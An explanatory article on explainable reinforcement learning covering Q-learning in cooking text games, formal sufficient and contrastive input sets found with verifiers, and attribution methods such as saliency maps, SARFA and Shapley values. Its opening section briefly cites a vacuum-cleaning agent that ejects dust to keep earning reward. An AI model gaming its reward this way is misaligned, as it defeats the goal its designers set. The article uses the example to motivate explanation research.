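# Explaining reinforcement-learning decisions by their decisive inputs, and whether non-experts understand the result

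## How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses an action, and what is to be explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, steer robots and plan medical treatments. In most of this work, a neural network stores what the agent has learned, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent chose an action.

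Research in explainable reinforcement learning tries to recover the reasons for an agent's actions. The field is fairly young, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. One motive for this research is that agents sometimes earn their reward in ways their designers never intended. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. A common way to explain an action is to identify the few inputs it depended on, out of the hundreds an agent may read.

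### A cooking game

Text-based games are a convenient example because a person can read everything the agent reads. Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) generated more than 500 of them, all about cooking, for *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*. The player has to find a recipe, gather the ingredients and process each one according to the recipe. Collecting an ingredient earns a point, and so does processing it correctly. Processing it wrongly, such as by slicing a carrot that should be diced, ends the game. The player must also find the right tools, such as a knife for cutting or an oven for roasting, and has at most 50 steps.

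The state is the description of the situation at a given step. In these games it takes the form of a knowledge graph, which is a set of labelled links (edges) between named things (nodes). The edge (potato, needs, diced) records what the recipe demands, and (potato, in, player) records that the player is carrying the potato. At the lowest of the four difficulty levels a game has about 17 objects, and the agent chooses at each step among 11 or 12 actions on average, such as "take knife from counter" or "slice potato with knife". The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns the state into an action. (Some policies give each action a probability instead of picking one outright.)

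A good policy has to account for rewards beyond the next one. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Adhikari and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a point one step away is worth 0.9 now and a point two steps away is worth 0.81.

Suppose the agent holds a potato, the recipe calls for diced potato, and the knife lies on the counter. The agent must hold both the ingredient and a knife to cut anything, a rule *Asking for Knowledge* (2022) states for the same kind of game. If we count only the point for dicing and assume the agent plays well afterwards, taking the knife is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it earns nothing immediately and the point follows one step later. Opening the fridge first delays the point by another step and is worth 0.81. The agent therefore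 takes the knife. Once it has the knife, dicing is worth 1 and slicing is worth 0, because slicing ends the game.

The agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, the method behind the agents in these games, it corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for taking the knife is 0.5, the estimate for the best action in the next state is 1, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.54. After enough repetitions, the point earned for dicing also raises the estimates for the earlier moves that made it possible.

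There are too many states to keep these values in a table, so a network estimates them. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the same cooking games. Their network took the state and one available action as input and returned a single score. It scored every available action this way, and the agent took the action with the highest score. This method also works when the available actions change from step to step. The task is then to explain why "take knife" scored higher than the ten or so other available actions.

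### What the policy reads

An input element is any separable part of the policy's input, and what counts as one depends on the agent. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) studies the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its network takes nine numbers as input: readings from a laser range finder, plus the distance and angle to the target. Each of these numbers is an input element with its own meaning.

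An agent that plays Atari games takes pixels as input. A person learns almost nothing from a single pixel, so the usual element is a region of the image, which a researcher can blur to see whether the agent's decision changes. For a chess agent, the natural elements are objects, and Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that removes one piece from the board at a time. For an agent that takes a graph as input, the elements are nodes and edges.

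Each edge in a graph is a small statement about the world. Mu and colleagues argue that this makes graphs easy to follow even for people outside the field, but their experiments measured the agent's scores, not people's understanding. The argument also depends on where the graph comes from. Mu and colleagues took theirs from the game engine, so every edge is true and has a name. The main agent of Adhikari and colleagues had to infer its graph from the game's text. It stored the graph as a strength between −1 and 1 for each of 10 relations between each pair of 99 entities, or nearly 100,000 numbers in all. Adhikari and colleagues did not expect people to be able to interpret this graph.

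To compute on a graph, these agents use a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In every round, each node gathers the lists of its neighbours, combines them (by adding them up, for instance) and uses the result to update its own list:

h(u) ← UPDATE( h(u), AGGREGATE{ h(v) : v is a neighbour of u } )

Here h(u) is the list held by node u, and training sets the weights inside the two functions. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) compares a node's neighbourhood to the small patch around each pixel that an image network processes. After k rounds, a node's list contains information from up to k steps away (textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model*). In the kitchen, "player" has a link to "potato" and "potato" has a link to "diced". One round brings both facts to the potato node, and a second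 round brings some information about "diced" to the player node. Adhikari and colleagues ran six rounds, with weights that differ by relation, so that "needs diced" and "is diced" have different effects. By the sixth round, almost any edge in a small kitchen may have affected almost any node. This mixing lets the network combine distant facts, but it also prevents anyone from simply looking up which edges a choice depended on.

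### What an explanation can be about

Asking why an agent diced the potato just now is different from asking how it cooks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) separates explanations of a single action from explanations of long-term behaviour, and Saulières adds an intermediate kind, which explains a particular stretch of play. Two edges might explain why the agent diced the potato, but they would give little idea of what it does in the next room.

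One way to explain a whole policy is to show people a selection of important states. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that selects states by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. When the agent is holding the knife, the gap between dicing and slicing is 1, so a summary should include that state. The choice between the knife and the fridge matters much less, because the gap is 0.09.

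Explanations also differ in how they relate to the network. Many methods explain a trained network from outside, either by altering its inputs and observing the output or by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. The alternative is to build a policy whose reasons people can read. Mu and colleagues tried this with a hybrid policy in which a network chooses the type of action and a rule over named edges chooses the action itself. A decision tree's branches are the actual reasons for an action only when the tree replaces the network and does the acting. Otherwise the tree is a hypothesis about the network, possibly a good one, and Milani and colleagues point out that it explains the approximation rather than the original policy.

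An answer can name the inputs behind an action (the potato needs dicing, and the player is holding it) or the action's expected consequences (dicing earns a point and brings the meal closer). Either kind of answer can be selective, giving only a few of the causes, or contrastive, comparing the chosen action with a stated alternative.

Whether an explanation describes a decision's inputs or its consequences can matter a good deal to the person receiving it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pacman, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy was 53.0% with a video of the agent's play from a similar moment in its training, 34.9% with a description of the rewards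 the agent expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence describing the next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map, which is a picture of the input with the most influential regions highlighted.

The result suggests that people cannot easily infer an agent's goal from a picture of where it is "looking". It does not establish that inputs are the wrong thing to explain, because the question was about goals, which favours explanations that look ahead. An engineer who suspects that a robot is ignoring one of its sensors would ask a different question.

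### Why sequences make this harder

Many explanation methods come from work on classifiers, which sort photographs or loan applications into categories. A network that maps a state to an action has inputs and outputs much like a classifier's, so the methods are fairly easy to apply to it. However, they don't account for the fact that an agent acts many times in a row.

An agent's actions affect its later inputs. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that must pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. If a user asks why the agent has just moved right, the best answer may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago. A saliency map would leave out that earlier action because it shows only the current state.

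Accounting for the links between steps can also make explanations shorter. Bassan and colleagues looked for the smallest set of inputs that would guarantee an agent's actions over a run of up to 14 steps in a similar grid world. When they explained each step separately and combined the results, the sets averaged 35 inputs. When they took into account how each state follows from the last, the average fell to 7, because earlier steps already settle much of what determines a later action.

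Another difficulty is that an agent's actions don't come with correct labels, as photographs of cats do. In a kitchen, picking up the potato before the knife may be exactly as good as the reverse. As Towers and colleagues point out, researchers have therefore mostly tested whether people can use an explanation to predict the agent's next action, although training optimises the sum of rewards over a whole game. In their own test, they trained each agent on a known reward, so that there is a true goal to identify.

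Finally, the reason for a move may lie many steps ahead. Taking the knife earns nothing immediately, and its whole value of 0.9 comes from a point that the agent has not yet scored. Anyone who has cooked can understand an explanation that lists (potato, needs, diced) and (potato, in, player), because they can supply the missing step, but a reader may not be able to do this for an unfamiliar task. Some reasons are not in the state. Gajcin and Dusparic's agent sometimes crosses ice, at the risk of a large penalty, because it puts speed above safety. A more cautious agent could walk around the ice in exactly the same state.

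### Two questions

One question about the method is its faithfulness, meaning how well its explanations match what the policy actually computes. Suppose that nearly all the training recipes asked for dicing, and the network simply learned to dice whatever it holds once it has a knife. An explanation that cites (potato, needs, diced) would then sound right but be wrong. Milani and colleagues warn of this risk in systems that learn from people's explanations of actions and then produce plausible sentences with no grounding in the agent's own decision process.

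Another question is whether non-experts can use what the method finds. A non-expert is a person without training in machine learning, who may still know the task very well. Gajcin and Dusparic observed in 2022 that most methods served developers and experts. Some recent work still relies on experts. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents through learned graphs of cause and effect, needs experts to specify the concepts in those graphs, and its user study drew on a small group of domain experts. Asking people whether they understood is also not enough, because in the Ms. Pacman study, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how often they were right.

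A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A complete and accurate list of forty edges may not help a cook understand the decision. A short sentence about dicing may satisfy the cook even if it has nothing to do with how the network chose the action.

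## Inputs that are enough to fix an action, and inputs that can change it

The cooking agent that dices whatever it holds once it has a knife may not use the edge (potato, needs, diced) in its choice. One way to test this is to delete the edge and see whether the agent still dices. A single trial isn't conclusive, because the edge might matter only in combination with others. Formal explanation methods replace the trial with a proof that covers every combination of values. Such a proof requires an exact definition of "the action depends on these inputs". It could mean that the inputs are enough to fix the action, or that changing them can change the action, and the two definitions can give quite different answers.

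### One rule, several answers

Suppose a robot reads three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. It stops if x3 = 1, or if x1 and x2 are both 1. Otherwise it drives on. For example, x3 might be a bumper switch, and x1 and x2 weaker warning signals that stop the robot only when both are on. The input is (1,1,1), so the robot stops.

A set of inputs S is sufficient if holding its members at their actual values fixes the action, whatever the other inputs are. In symbols, for a policy N, an actual input v and the action a = N(v):

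for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then N(x) = a

The set {3} is sufficient because x3 = 1 stops the robot whatever the other inputs are. The set {1,2} is also sufficient, as is {1,3}, although input 1 is unnecessary there. The set of all inputs is always sufficient. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer members. Here {3} and {1,2} are both minimal, but only {3} is minimum.

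A contrastive example is a set of inputs C whose alteration can change the action while all the other inputs stay as they are:

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and N(x) ≠ a

Switching x3 alone to 0 changes nothing, because x1 and x2 still stop the robot. Switching x1 or x2 alone does nothing either, because of x3. A tester who altered one input at a time would conclude that the robot ignores all three. It takes a pair to make the robot drive on, and the minimal contrastive examples are {1,3} and {2,3}. (A contrastive example doesn't name a particular alternative action, so it differs from a contrastive explanation in the everyday sense of "why this rather than that?")

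So an action may not have a single decisive input. An engineer who received only the answer {3} would have a correct explanation, but would be wrong to infer that the robot doesn't read x1. Sufficiency also doesn't identify which cause actually produced an outcome. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, recall a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Under a theory of actual causation, Suzy's throw is the cause. Under sufficiency, either throw is a valid explanation, because either would have broken the bottle.

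This ambiguity arises when we explain a single decision. Across all the robot's decisions, there is only one minimal set of sufficient inputs, provided that every combination of inputs can occur. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) defines an input as relevant if two states that differ only in that input lead to different actions, and proves that the relevant inputs form the only minimal sufficient set. All three of the robot's inputs are relevant (x1 matters when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, for instance). But if two sensors always agree, some combinations can't occur. The robot can then do without either sensor but not both, so there are two minimal sets again.

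### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Every sufficient set shares at least one input with every contrastive example. If it shared none with one of them, changing the inputs in that example could change the action while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. Conversely, any set that overlaps every contrastive example is sufficient. If it weren't, changing some inputs outside the set could change the action, and those inputs would form a contrastive example that the set doesn't overlap.

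A hitting set is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive examples, and vice versa. For the robot, the contrastive examples are {1,3} and {2,3}, and their minimal hitting sets are {3} and {1,2}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Hitting both {3} and {1,2} requires 3 and either 1 or 2, which gives the contrastive examples {1,3} and {2,3} again.

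Bassan and colleagues explain how this duality is useful in practice. Neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their input, so small contrastive examples are often easy to find. A program can collect them all and compute their smallest hitting set, which is a minimum sufficient set. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, but existing solvers can usually do it.

### Searching with a verifier

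We found these sets for the robot by reading its rule, but a trained network can't be read that way, so the methods rely on a verifier. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It either finds input values within those ranges for which the output meets the condition or proves that there are none. To test whether a set S of inputs is sufficient, the methods fix the inputs in S at their actual values, let the others vary within their ranges, and use the verifier to search for values that lead to a different action. If no such values exist, S is sufficient.

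A greedy algorithm then finds a minimal set with one query per input. It starts with all the inputs held and tries to free them one at a time. An input stays free if the verifier proves that the action still can't change, and otherwise the algorithm holds it permanently. If it tries the robot's inputs in the order 1, 2, 3, it ends with {3}. If it tries input 3 first, it ends with {1,2}. The order affects what the explanation contains and how long it is. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

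Testing each input separately and freeing all those that pass would be faster but invalid. Each of the robot's inputs passes on its own, and freeing all three leaves nothing to stop the robot.

A single verification query is already an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for networks built from ReLU units (the common kind, which output zero for negative values), finding a minimum set is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ. Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP, so the search would probably remain hard even if each verification query took no time. Finding an approximately smallest set is also hard.

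### Explaining a run of several actions

Bassan and colleagues extended these definitions from one decision to a sequence. Their toy example also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot stops in state (1,1,1), then stops again in state (1,0,1), and that x3 never changes between steps. If we explain each step alone, the smallest explanation is x3 both times, so the combined explanation has two entries. The second entry is redundant, because fixing x3 at step one also fixes it at step two.

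The general definition uses a transition relation T, which specifies the states that can follow a given state and action. Take a run through states s₁, …, sₖ with actions a₁, …, aₖ. A k-step sufficient set is a list E₁, …, Eₖ, with one set of inputs for each step, such that:

for all states z₁, …, zₖ: if each state can follow the one before it under T, and each zᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the inputs in Eᵢ, then N(zᵢ) = aᵢ at every step

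Its size is the total number of entries across all the steps. A k-step contrastive example is a list of inputs that, if altered, can change at least one of the actions along a sequence of states that T allows.

The definition allows a later reading to "explain" an earlier action. In the toy example, holding x3 fixed only at step two is also sufficient, because x3 must then have had the same value at step one. This is logically valid, but few people would accept the later reading as a reason for the earlier action.

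Bassan and colleagues compared four ways to compute these lists. The one-shot method chains k copies of the network together, adds the transition rules and treats the result as one large network making one decision. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so this method quickly becomes impractical. The independent method explains each step separately and joins the results. The joined list is always sufficient but often much longer than necessary, as in the toy example.

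Incremental enumeration starts with every input held at every step. It applies the greedy algorithm to step one while all later inputs stay held, keeps the inputs that remain, and then repeats this for each later step in order. If freeing an input at the current step changes any action, the current action changes first, so each query needs only one copy of the network. In the toy run, if the algorithm has kept x3 at step one, it can free every input at step two.

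The incremental method never works backwards from later states, so its result is not always minimal under the definition as written. If it frees x3 first at step one, it keeps x1 and x2 there and then has to keep x3 at step two, although keeping only x3 at step two would have been enough. To find a minimum list, the method also has to explore every possible sufficient set at each step, which makes it slow.

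Reverse enumeration uses the duality. It finds the contrastive examples for each step in isolation, then works backwards to check whether the run could have reached the altered state. At step two of the toy run, altering x3 changes the action. Because x3 carries over between steps, it can only differ at step two if it also differed at step one, so the contrastive example grows to include both readings. If x3 could vary freely between steps, the example would stay the same. If the transition rules excluded the altered state, the algorithm would discard the example. Once it has all the contrastive examples, it computes their smallest hitting set.

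### GridWorld and TurtleBot

In the GridWorld experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Its eight inputs are its own two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and the readings from four sensors that detect an obstacle one or two squares away. The TurtleBot's nine inputs include seven laser readings, spaced 30 degrees apart. The transition rules describe simple physics. A step in GridWorld moves the agent by one square and leaves the target in place. When the TurtleBot turns by 30 degrees, its laser readings shift by one place, so six of the seven carry over.

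Bassan and colleagues recorded 200 runs and also explained the opening stretches of each, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for the TurtleBot. They allowed three hours of computing time for each step in a run. In the GridWorld results below, times and sizes are averages over the cases that each method finished.

| Goal | Method | Time (seconds) | Size (range) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
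| Minimal | One-shot | 304 | 33 (5–112) | 98% |
| Minimal | Independent | 1 | 34 (5–97) | 99.9% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 | 18 (5–78) | 99.7% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 | 14 (5–32) | 29.8% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 | 35 (5–98) | 98.3% |
| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 (5–9) | 17.9% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 | 7 (5–16) | 99.7% |

The explanations in the two independent rows are nearly the same size, so making each step's explanation as small as possible hardly helps if the method ignores the links between steps. Reverse enumeration is the only method that guarantees a minimum explanation and also finishes most of the time.

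The one-shot minimum row looks doubtful. Two methods that both return true minima should agree wherever both succeed, but this row's average of 14 is hard to reconcile with the average of 7 that reverse enumeration found across nearly all the cases.

The TurtleBot results followed the same pattern. Reverse enumeration took 267 seconds on average, solved 96.8% of cases and needed 5 inputs. The smallest possible explanations for each step, found independently, added up to 17 inputs.

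Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular scoring methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the actual input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Each method could select as many inputs as the guaranteed explanation contained, and it passed if its selection shared at least one input with every contrastive example. For single decisions in GridWorld, LIME's selection passed in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. For the TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method ever passed in more than 2.1% of cases.

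This is a severe test because the scoring methods aren't designed to find sufficient sets, and any wrong pick made them fail. In the three-input rule, for example, with one pick allowed, only x3 would pass. The results show that a few high-scoring inputs may not be enough to guarantee the action, but not how close the selections came to being sufficient.

### States that cannot occur

The condition "whatever the other inputs are" is very strong because it includes impossible states, such as one in a cooking game where the potato is both in the player's hand and in the fridge. Training never included such states, so the policy might do anything in them, and an explanation may have to include edges only to rule them out. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a common criticism of these definitions, that guarantees over the whole input space can make explanations too large or uninformative.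 *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds that explanations based on unrealistic inputs can mislead the people who use them.

The obvious remedy is to count only the states that can occur. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this makes sufficient sets smaller and contrastive examples larger. The transition relation already rules out some impossible states, which is why explanations in GridWorld are much shorter. But it mainly restricts which states can follow one another. The walls of a real room also constrain how neighbouring laser readings relate within a single state, and the TurtleBot's rules don't include that constraint.

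Usually nobody has a full list of the constraints. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes a proposal to infer them. The guarantee would then depend on whether the inferred constraints are right.

Even when the constraints are perfect, restricting the guarantee to possible states can make an explanation less faithful to the network. In a kitchen where the knife is always either on the counter or in the player's hand, a policy might read only the edge (knife, in, player). Given the constraint, the absence of (knife, on, counter) is also sufficient for the policy's action, although the policy never reads that edge. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) works out this problem for classifiers.

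The number of such explanations can be very large. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier reads a single feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. If there are 20 other features and all of them are 1, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient set. That gives 184,756 sets, in addition to the set containing only the feature the classifier reads.

Their solution is to prefer the explanation that applies to more of the possible states. This removes all 184,756 explanations, because the single feature covers every state they cover and more. But it also makes explanations considerably harder to compute, and it can't separate two inputs that always agree, since both cover the same states. To find out which of them the network uses, we have to test it on states that never occur, which the restriction was meant to avoid.

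### Larger networks and longer runs

Bassan and colleagues used tiny policies, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for the TurtleBot. Later methods handle much larger networks, but the main advances have been on image classifiers. These methods also weaken the guarantee by letting the free inputs move only a limited distance from their actual values. This limit makes verification easier and excludes many absurd inputs, but the explanation can now omit an input that would change the decision only if it moved a long way.

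In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained a network with about 230,000 ReLU units that recognises handwritten digits. When the verifier runs out of time, as it often does on networks of this size, the standard procedure keeps the input it was checking in the explanation, as if that input had been shown to matter. Over three test images, this procedure took about four hours per image and kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, every one because the verifier had timed out. The kept pixels formed a valid sufficient set, but none of them was known to be able to change the answer.

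De Palma and colleagues therefore put the unresolved pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer. Their method took about 74 minutes per image. It kept 457 pixels and found an actual change of answer for 207 of them.

*FAME* is faster because it replaces exact verification with approximate but conservative bounds. Suppose the chosen class leads by at least 5 points, and the bounds show that each of three inputs can reduce the lead by at most 1.5. Together they can reduce it by at most 4.5, so the method can free all three at once without choosing an order. Loose bounds may make it keep inputs it could have freed, and a slower exact search can then remove some of them. Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to produce the first guaranteed explanations for a ResNet, a standard type of deep image network.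 *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also worked with image classifiers, and sped up the search by starting with a simplified version of the network and refining it when necessary.

Another option is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model processes each input separately and adds up the results, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) computes guaranteed explanations for these models. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which some inputs interact. If the interactions have a suitable structure, the number of queries falls from exponential to linear. However, the paper notes that verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that guarantees of any kind get harder to provide as policies grow.

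Frenkel and Rutman Moshe studied longer runs instead, including runs that never end, for which minimal sets may not exist. Suppose a system grants every request from a user, and we want to explain why it issues infinitely many grants. Any infinite collection of requests is sufficient, but we can always remove one more request and still have infinitely many, so no sufficient set is minimal. This example has no minimal sets of the other kind either. The duality also fails in this setting, because one family of minimal sets no longer determines the other.

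They suggest giving the reason as a pattern over time, such as "the user keeps making requests". A unique minimal pattern always exists, but it is the set of all input sequences that produce the outcome. It is therefore the same for every run with that outcome and reveals little about any particular run. Their prototype handles small hand-coded systems but not neural policies.

### What a guaranteed set leaves unexplained

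In one GridWorld example, an eight-step run has 64 input values, but the explanation lists only five: part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at step six. If these five are fixed, the agent takes the same route whatever the other 59 values are. This helps a reader check whether the agent relies on a particular sensor. The explanation doesn't show why the route was good or what the agent would have done if the sensor reading had been different.

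Bassan and colleagues judged explanations by their size and computing time, reasoning that smaller ones tend to be more meaningful. Size is easy to measure, but {3} and {1,2} refer to different parts of the robot, and a mechanic may need the longer set. For one handwritten digit, De Palma and colleagues found the standard sufficient set too large to be meaningful, while the pixels known to change the answer pointed to a recognisable alteration of the digit.

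## Scoring each input by how much it matters

Guaranteeing that a set of inputs is sufficient requires a verifier, and exact verification is still infeasible for most networks that play video games from pixels. The usual alternative is to give each input element an attribution score, a number for how much it matters to the output. In the simplest methods, a program alters one element, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. This works on a network of any size but provides no guarantee. A score's meaning depends on which output the program measures and what it substitutes for the original input.

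### Blurring part of the screen

Early saliency maps for Atari agents used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. These maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) suggest this is partly because a gradient may point towards changes that make no physical sense in the game. Instead of using gradients, they blurred a small region of the screen.

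Their agents see the game as a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels. To score one location, the program makes a blurred copy A of the current frame I and blends it into the original around that location:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here M is a grid of weights, highest at the chosen location and fading with distance, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. In Pong, blurring the area around the ball gives the network less precise information about where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that might affect the network's output.

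The network then processes both versions of the frame. It has two outputs: a raw score for each action, which a further step converts into a probability, and a value estimate, which is the total reward it expects. The saliency of the location for each output is:

policy saliency = ½ × the sum over all actions of (raw score before − raw score after)²

value saliency = ½ × (value before − value after)²

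If the blur changes the raw scores of three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the policy saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes about 256 blurs per frame. It then colours the screen blue for policy saliency and red for value saliency.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that works because the game is entirely predictable. From watching it play, they had first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

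That may be right, but the low score doesn't show that the agent ignores the ball. The network has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. If the network has already computed the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball now will change little.

### Removing whole objects

A patch of screen may contain half a ghost and some wall. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored objects instead. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it with the background colour and measures the change in the value of the chosen action:

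saliency of an object = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Unlike the squared blur score, this number can be positive or negative. If painting out a ghost in Ms. Pacman raises the action's value, the ghost gets a negative score, which means its presence is bad for the agent. The amount of computation grows only with the number of objects on the screen, which is usually small.

However, an action value reflects how good the whole situation is, as well as how good the action is. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem using a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but both of the earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes White's position much worse whichever move White plays.

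Removing a black pawn from the same position leaves the chosen move as good as before but makes another bishop move much better. Any method that adds up changes over all the actions will therefore highlight the pawn, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the trap.

### Keeping only what concerns the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed a score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), to deal with both problems. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1. For the chosen action â, the share is:

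P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all actions. Δp is the fall in this share when the program removes an input. If the removal lowers every action's value equally, as with the white queen, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The second step looks only at the other actions. The program computes their shares among themselves, before and after the removal, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure that is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. It then combines the two quantities:

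K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either is low. An input therefore scores highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action in particular and leaves the ranking of the other actions mostly unchanged.

Suppose an agent has three actions with values 3, 1 and 1, and chooses the first. The table compares object saliency with SARFA for three possible effects of removing an input.

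| Effect of the removal | New values | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions get worse (like the queen) | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action gets worse | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.62 |
| One alternative gets better (like the pawn) | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

SARFA handles the queen well, but the pawn still gets a fairly high score because the penalty is weak when there are so few actions. With two equally good alternatives, K can't fall below 0.59, whereas with 30 it can fall to 0.23, so the method suits chess better than a game with four buttons. It's also debatable whether the pawn deserves a penalty, since a player who asks why White didn't make the other bishop move needs to know about the pawn.

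SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. In the cooking game, taking the knife was worth 0.9 and opening the fridge 0.81. If these were the only two actions, the knife's share would be 52%, although the agent always takes it. If we multiplied every reward by 100, the agent would behave the same way, but the knife's share would rise to 99.99% and the SARFA scores would change too.

To test the method, Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the majority view better than either earlier method's, and combining K and Δp worked better than using either alone. This shows that the maps agree with experts about what matters in a position, but not that they are faithful to Stockfish, which may have chosen the same move for other reasons.

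### Adding inputs in every order

All these methods alter one input at a time, so they can miss inputs that back each other up. For example, the robot stops if x3 = 1, or if x1 and x2 are both 1. When all three inputs are 1, changing any one of them still leaves the robot stopping, so each input scores zero.

Shapley values avoid this by considering combinations of inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. For the robot, we first set every input to 0, which stands for its absence, and then restore the inputs one at a time. The input that makes the robot stop gets the credit. We repeat this for every possible order.

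| Order of restoring | Input that makes the robot stop |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 |

The input x3 gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The values of x1 and x2 are 1/6 each. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs come first:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

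Here n is the number of inputs, v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are present, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out input i. For x1, only the set {2} contributes, with a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

Shapley proved that only this way of dividing the credit meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total change in the output. An input that never makes a difference gets a score of zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get equal scores. Finally, if we mix two outputs in fixed proportions, their scores mix in the same proportions.

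These conditions make the division fair, but the average doesn't show how the inputs work together. A second robot could stop with probability 2/3 if only x3 is on, with x1 and x2 each adding 1/6. Its Shapley values would match the first robot's, at 2/3 for x3 and 1/6 each for x1 and x2, yet x3 alone guarantees that only the first robot stops. An engineer therefore can't tell from the scores which sets of inputs are sufficient.

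### Behaviour, performance and value estimates

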